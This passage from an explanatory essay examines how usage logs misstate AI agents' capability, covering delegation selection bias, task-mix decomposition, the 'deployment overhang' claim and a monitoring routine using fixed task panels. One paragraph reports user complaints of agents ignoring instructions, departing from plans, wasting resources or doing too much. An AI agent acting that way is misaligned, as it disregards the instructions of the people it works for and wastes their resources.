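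Llama 3.3 70B shows how misleading that can be. On mathematics problems where it retrieved a skill, its success rate was 14.2 points higher than on the others. But on those 99 problems, access to the library turned 42 right answers wrong and only 3 wrong answers right, a net loss of 39.4 points. By Cho and Park's figures, the loss on the other problems was even larger, about 44 points, and without the library the model's success rate was already about 10 points higher on the problems where it chose to retrieve a skill. The formula gives 10 − 39.4 + 44 = 14.6, which matches the 14.2 apart from rounding.

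The bias can also go the other way. On one set of coding problems, Qwen3-235B did 7 points worse where it had retrieved a skill than where it hadn't, even though access to the skill library had raised its success on those problems by 15.5 points. The problems were short and the library was small, so the effect sizes may not carry over to long agent tasks. Cho and Park also caution that each model chose its own problems, so the effects don't measure how well it uses skills in general.

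A firm can copy the design by running the agent on random samples of delegated and kept tasks, using the same instruction format and no user for both. The difference between the two success rates then can't come from users helping more with the tasks they delegated.

### Give every agent the same tasks

A fixed task set, such as the one behind METR's time horizon, removes users' choice of what to delegate, though people still decide which tasks enter the set. Using the same tasks also makes comparisons between agents more precise. *UserSWE* (2026) ran eleven agents on the same 72 tasks and compared them task by task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

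The largest example covers ordinary office work as well as software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, collected 60,845 ratings of language models' answers on 6,648 tasks from O*NET. The raters had worked in the relevant occupation and didn't know that the answers came from AI. They judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that were better.

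These rates pool 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, so they understate what current models can do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The models wrote answers of up to 700 words and did not edit files or operate software, so the study measures only part of what an agent needs to do.

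Although no user chose which of these tasks to delegate, GPT-4 had filtered them in a similar way. It screened O*NET's 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 on which it expected a language model to reduce the time needed by at least 10%. Many of the tasks it removed were physical work. If the models had failed all the removed tasks, and the rated tasks were typical of those GPT-4 kept, the 60% would fall to about 38% across all the O*NET tasks.

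GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, and the researchers kept only those that a model could answer in text using the information provided. This leaves out the work of finding a missing file or asking a colleague what a request means, which is often why people keep a task. Raters picked tasks from a list for their occupation, and the researchers replaced any example a rater rejected as unrealistic. By July 2026 the ratings covered 58% of the tasks in the survey. The averages don't account for how much time workers spend on each task.

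Success fell by only about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in task length, a much flatter slope than METR's. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that METR's tasks are a different kind of work. The way the examples were written may also have contributed, since a description with all the necessary facts may remove much of what makes a long job hard. A firm could test this by auditing the same kept tasks twice, once from the original ticket and once from a complete brief.

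## Track capability as models and users change

An audit covers one model over a short period. When a better model replaces it, users start delegating harder tasks that they used to do themselves, so the success rate in the logs may not rise.

### How a better agent can leave the success rate unchanged

The three teams described earlier rank their tickets in the same order. If the agent's chance of success falls evenly from 91% at the top of the ranking to 31% at the bottom, its capability is 61%. Users in the third team delegate the top 60% of tickets, where the chance is at least 55%, so the success rate in their log is 73%.

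With a better model, the chance of success falls only from 91% to 55% across the tasks. Every task now meets the users' standard, so they delegate everything. Capability has risen by 12 points to 73%, but the success rate in the log stays at 73% because it still averages chances between 91% and 55%.

When success falls linearly, the observed rate depends only on the agent's chance of success on the best task and the lowest chance users accept, and neither has changed. The improvement appears instead in the number of tasks the agent completes, which rose from 438 to 730 per 1,000 tasks.

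The completion rate in the log can also change when the model's capability hasn't. Users need time to notice that a new model is better, so at first they may delegate the same 60% of tasks as before. If the new model completes 80% of those, and the rate falls to 73% as users delegate the rest, anyone watching the chart might think the model had got worse.

| Situation | Share delegated | Success rate in the log | Capability |
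|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 73% | 61% |
| Better model, before users adjust | 60% | 80% | 73% |
| Better model, after users adjust | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Old model, users become choosier | 40% | 79% | 61% |
| Old model, managers set a target for delegation | 80% | 67% | 61% |

### Split the change into task mix and success on like tasks

An analyst can try to separate the effect of users delegating different kinds of task from the effect of the agent doing better or worse on the same kinds. Demographers have split differences between rates this way since a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa. The calculation needs each kind's share of the delegated tasks and its success rate in both periods:

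change in observed rate = sum over kinds of (change in share × average success rate) + sum over kinds of (average share × change in success rate).

Each average is the midpoint of the values for the two periods. The first sum is the effect of the change in task mix, and the second is the effect of the change in success on similar tasks.

Suppose managers in the example workplace press users to delegate more, and users hand over 40% of the unpromising tasks instead of 10%. The agent hasn't changed, but it now completes 336 of 400 delegated routine tasks and 80 of 200 hard ones, so the observed rate falls from 80.4% to 69.3%. Routine tasks make up a smaller share of the log, which accounts for 3.4 points of the drop. The other 7.7 points come from lower success rates within each label, which fall from 88.2% to 84% on routine tasks and from 56.4% to 40% on hard ones.

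Users are delegating less promising tasks within each label, but an analyst would conclude that the agent had got worse at both kinds of task. If the analyst also had a record of users' impressions of the tasks, they would attribute the whole drop to task mix.

Unrecorded difficulty can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model arrives during the push to delegate more, and raises success on unpromising tasks from 60% to 81% for routine ones and from 20% to 47% for hard ones. Observed success stays at 88% on routine tasks and 56% on hard ones, so splitting the results by label shows no change in the agent. The overall observed rate falls by 3 points, even though capability rises by 12.

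The work within real categories also changes. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The split can account for those shifts, but the estimated value of the work also rose within categories, by about 32% for fixing code and 43% for building something new. Success rates on sessions that produced code rose over the same months. If more valuable tasks are harder, the rise in success rates understates how much the models improved. However, value is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a model estimated it from what freelancers charge, and some well-paid work may be easy for an agent.

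Complaints about agents are another sign that tasks may have grown. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified failures that users described on Reddit from January 2025 to June 2026. The share that involved ignoring instructions or departing from a plan fell from 31% to 21%, while the share that involved running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early rose. One explanation they suggest is that models got better at following instructions, so users gave them larger tasks. But these are shares of all complaints, so when one kind of failure becomes rarer, the others' shares rise even if those failures are no more common.

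Task mix can change for reasons unrelated to agents. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic attributes partly to school holidays. In a later report, Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork (its agent for office work) on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Comparing the same days of the week and times of year removes some of this variation.

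The amount of help users give the agent can also change. In the same report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The median conversation that produced a blog post, for example, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. If a firm's staff switch from back-and-forth to single prompts, success on similar tasks could fall even as the agent improves, because it gets less help.

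### Do users grant agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, usage logs understate what agents can do.

The main evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic would expect jumps at those releases if autonomy depended only on capability, so it infers that existing models could already have worked for longer.

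Sudden jumps in capability could explain smooth growth equally well if users take time to discover them. In the ranking example, capability jumps by 12 points on release day, but delegation may climb over several weeks. A series of releases could then produce a steady rise, even with only a short lag after each one. The chart also shows a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and the product improved throughout.

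The 99.9th percentile also depends on who is using the product. If newcomers double the number of turns but add no long ones, the top 0.1% of all turns is the top 0.2% of the original users' turns, so the percentile falls even if nobody changes their habits. Something like this may have happened after mid-January, when the figure declined while the number of users doubled. The newsletter Latent Space reads the chart as rebounding when Opus 4.6 came out. That is consistent with the new model raising the figure, but a single rebound is weak evidence.

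Anthropic also compares its longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these are different quantities, since METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while turn length measures how long Claude ran. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the two figures would match. A faster model would have shorter turns without being less capable. One long task can also take several turns, because a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question.

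Even with matching units, the horizon's 50% success rate is a poor standard for how much autonomy users should grant. METR's tests have no real-world consequences, whereas users who would lose a lot from an unnoticed error may sensibly delegate only shorter tasks.

The study's figures from inside Anthropic are more direct. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, in which case staff may have been giving Claude Code about as much autonomy as each model could handle. But the success figure covers only the hardest category of task, while the intervention figure covers all sessions, so interventions per session would have fallen anyway if staff had started bringing more small jobs. Claude judged both difficulty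 and success. The study also gives no starting rate, so "doubled" could mean from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

How users supervise an agent is mixed evidence of its capability. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason, given for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Giving Claude some of the autonomy that users withheld would therefore probably have produced worse results.

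Some overhang is likely after every release, because people adjust their beliefs about AI slowly. The study doesn't show how large the overhang is or whether it lasts. To measure it, someone would have to give agents more autonomy on randomly chosen tasks and check the results.

### When users stop collecting evidence

A user who sees an agent fail may stop giving it that kind of task, and so have no way to find out that the failure was bad luck or that a newer model would succeed. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Underestimates of an option therefore last longer than overestimates, which people correct as they keep trying it.

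Suppose 100 users each try an agent on two tasks of a kind that it completes 60% of the time. On average, 16 of them see two failures and give up. The other 84 delegate ten more tasks each. If users judge the agent by their own results, their average estimate of its success rate is 52%, and the 16 who gave up believe it never succeeds. The success rate in the pooled log is still about 60%, because every attempt had the same chance of success. An analyst who averaged the users' individual success rates would also get 52%.

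Now suppose a new model completes 90% of these tasks. The 84 users who kept delegating will soon notice, but the other 16 won't unless somebody tells them. If those 16 are the only people who handle database migrations, the log will contain no migrations for the new model.

Users don't have to give up completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that averages come out too low whenever people take a smaller second sample after a worse first one. In one example, learners try an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was above zero and once more if it wasn't. The true average is zero, but 59% of the learners end up with a negative average. The bias fades as people gather more results.

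Experienced users seem fairly forgiving of failures. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 frequent users descriptions of failures and asked how likely they would be to delegate again afterwards. People who had experienced a failure rated their willingness about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible. The change they most often reported making was to their instructions. However, the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had abandoned agents after a bad failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that several participants checked an agent's later work more carefully after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. If most users react this way, failures will often change how much help the agent gets as well as which tasks it gets.

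In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 people, those who used Claude with the least human involvement thought AI could do the largest share of their work. They may have learned this by delegating or delegated because they already believed it, and the usage data can't separate these explanations.

### When software learns from the log

A routing program that decides which tickets go to the agent can have the same problem if the firm retrains it on the log. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study models whose decisions affect both how people behave and which outcomes anyone sees. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if people's behaviour never changes.

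Their proof can be restated with tickets. Suppose 90% of tickets are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind, and the agent would complete them all. The router has one setting, which can't go below zero, for how much more promising it rates the rare kind. If every outcome were available, the best setting would be zero. But if the setting starts slightly above zero, the router delegates only rare tickets, and all of them succeed. Retraining on those successes raises the setting to its maximum, and the router then rejects the 90% of tickets that are common with high confidence. A more flexible router might be less confident, but it would still have no outcomes for the common kind.

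In a simulated lending market, Valdrighi and colleagues compared several ways of retraining over 400 rounds. A doubly robust estimator performed very badly, possibly because the strict cut-off for loans left no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. The best method used similar accepted applicants to set limits on how likely rejected applicants were to repay, then trained for the worst case within those limits. It performed almost as well as a lender that saw every outcome. But it requires knowing how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, which a lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

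The agent's developer can create a different loop by tuning the agent for the tasks people hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who delegates a category of task only if the agent does better on it than they would. The developer sees which categories people delegate, optimises the agent for those, and repeats this as delegation changes. The combined performance of person and agent improves until the design stops changing, but the final design may not be the best one. In one example with four categories, the final agent serves two of them, while the best design would serve only one of the other two and act in nearly the opposite way. In simulations with many features, the results were usually close to the best possible.

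Tuning an agent can make its usage log increasingly misleading. Suppose users delegate half of their tasks, and the agent can complete 70% of the tasks in each half. After tuning, it can complete 90% of the delegated half but only 40% of the rest. The log shows a gain of 20 points, while capability across all tasks has fallen from 70% to 65%. Users lose nothing if they keep doing the other half themselves, but a firm that relied on the log when planning to delegate everything would overestimate the agent's completion rate by 25 points.

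### A monitoring routine

The most reliable way to compare models over time is to run each one on a fixed panel of tasks. A firm could draw 100 tasks at random from its full list, including those users chose not to delegate, and save the instructions, files and grading criteria. If a new model completes 18 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one completed, its estimated capability is 12 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Drawing a separate sample of 100 tasks for each model would widen the margin to about 13 points.

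Panels go out of date as the firm's work changes, and a panel on which every model scores near 100% can't show further progress. The firm could replace a fifth of the tasks each quarter and run the current model on both outgoing and incoming tasks, so that a change in the panel doesn't look like a change in the agent. If it changes the judge, it should regrade some old results. Nobody should use the panel to tune the agent or its instructions.

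Every report of the success rate should also give the share of tasks delegated, for each kind of task. Multiplying the two gives the worst-case lower bound on capability. In the ranking example, this bound rises from 43.8% to 73% while the success rate stays the same. If the delegated share rises and the success rate holds steady, the agent has probably improved, though users may also be choosing better or helping more. If the share rises and the success rate falls, capability could have risen or fallen. Recording the model version and the number of human interventions also helps.

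A small, regular audit covers the tasks the log misses. In the example workplace, running the agent each month on 20 randomly chosen tasks that users kept for themselves would estimate its capability on such tasks with a margin of about 12 points, or about 7 after three months if the model stays the same. The firm should start a new count whenever the model changes. It should also share the results with users, so that those who gave up on delegating a kind of task can learn when the agent now completes it.

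In the ranking example, the audit would show that the new model is better before users changed their habits. Of the tasks users keep for themselves, the old model completes 43% and the new one completes 62%. Users were willing to delegate any task with at least a 55% chance of success, so the firm would know immediately that they were keeping tasks worth delegating.
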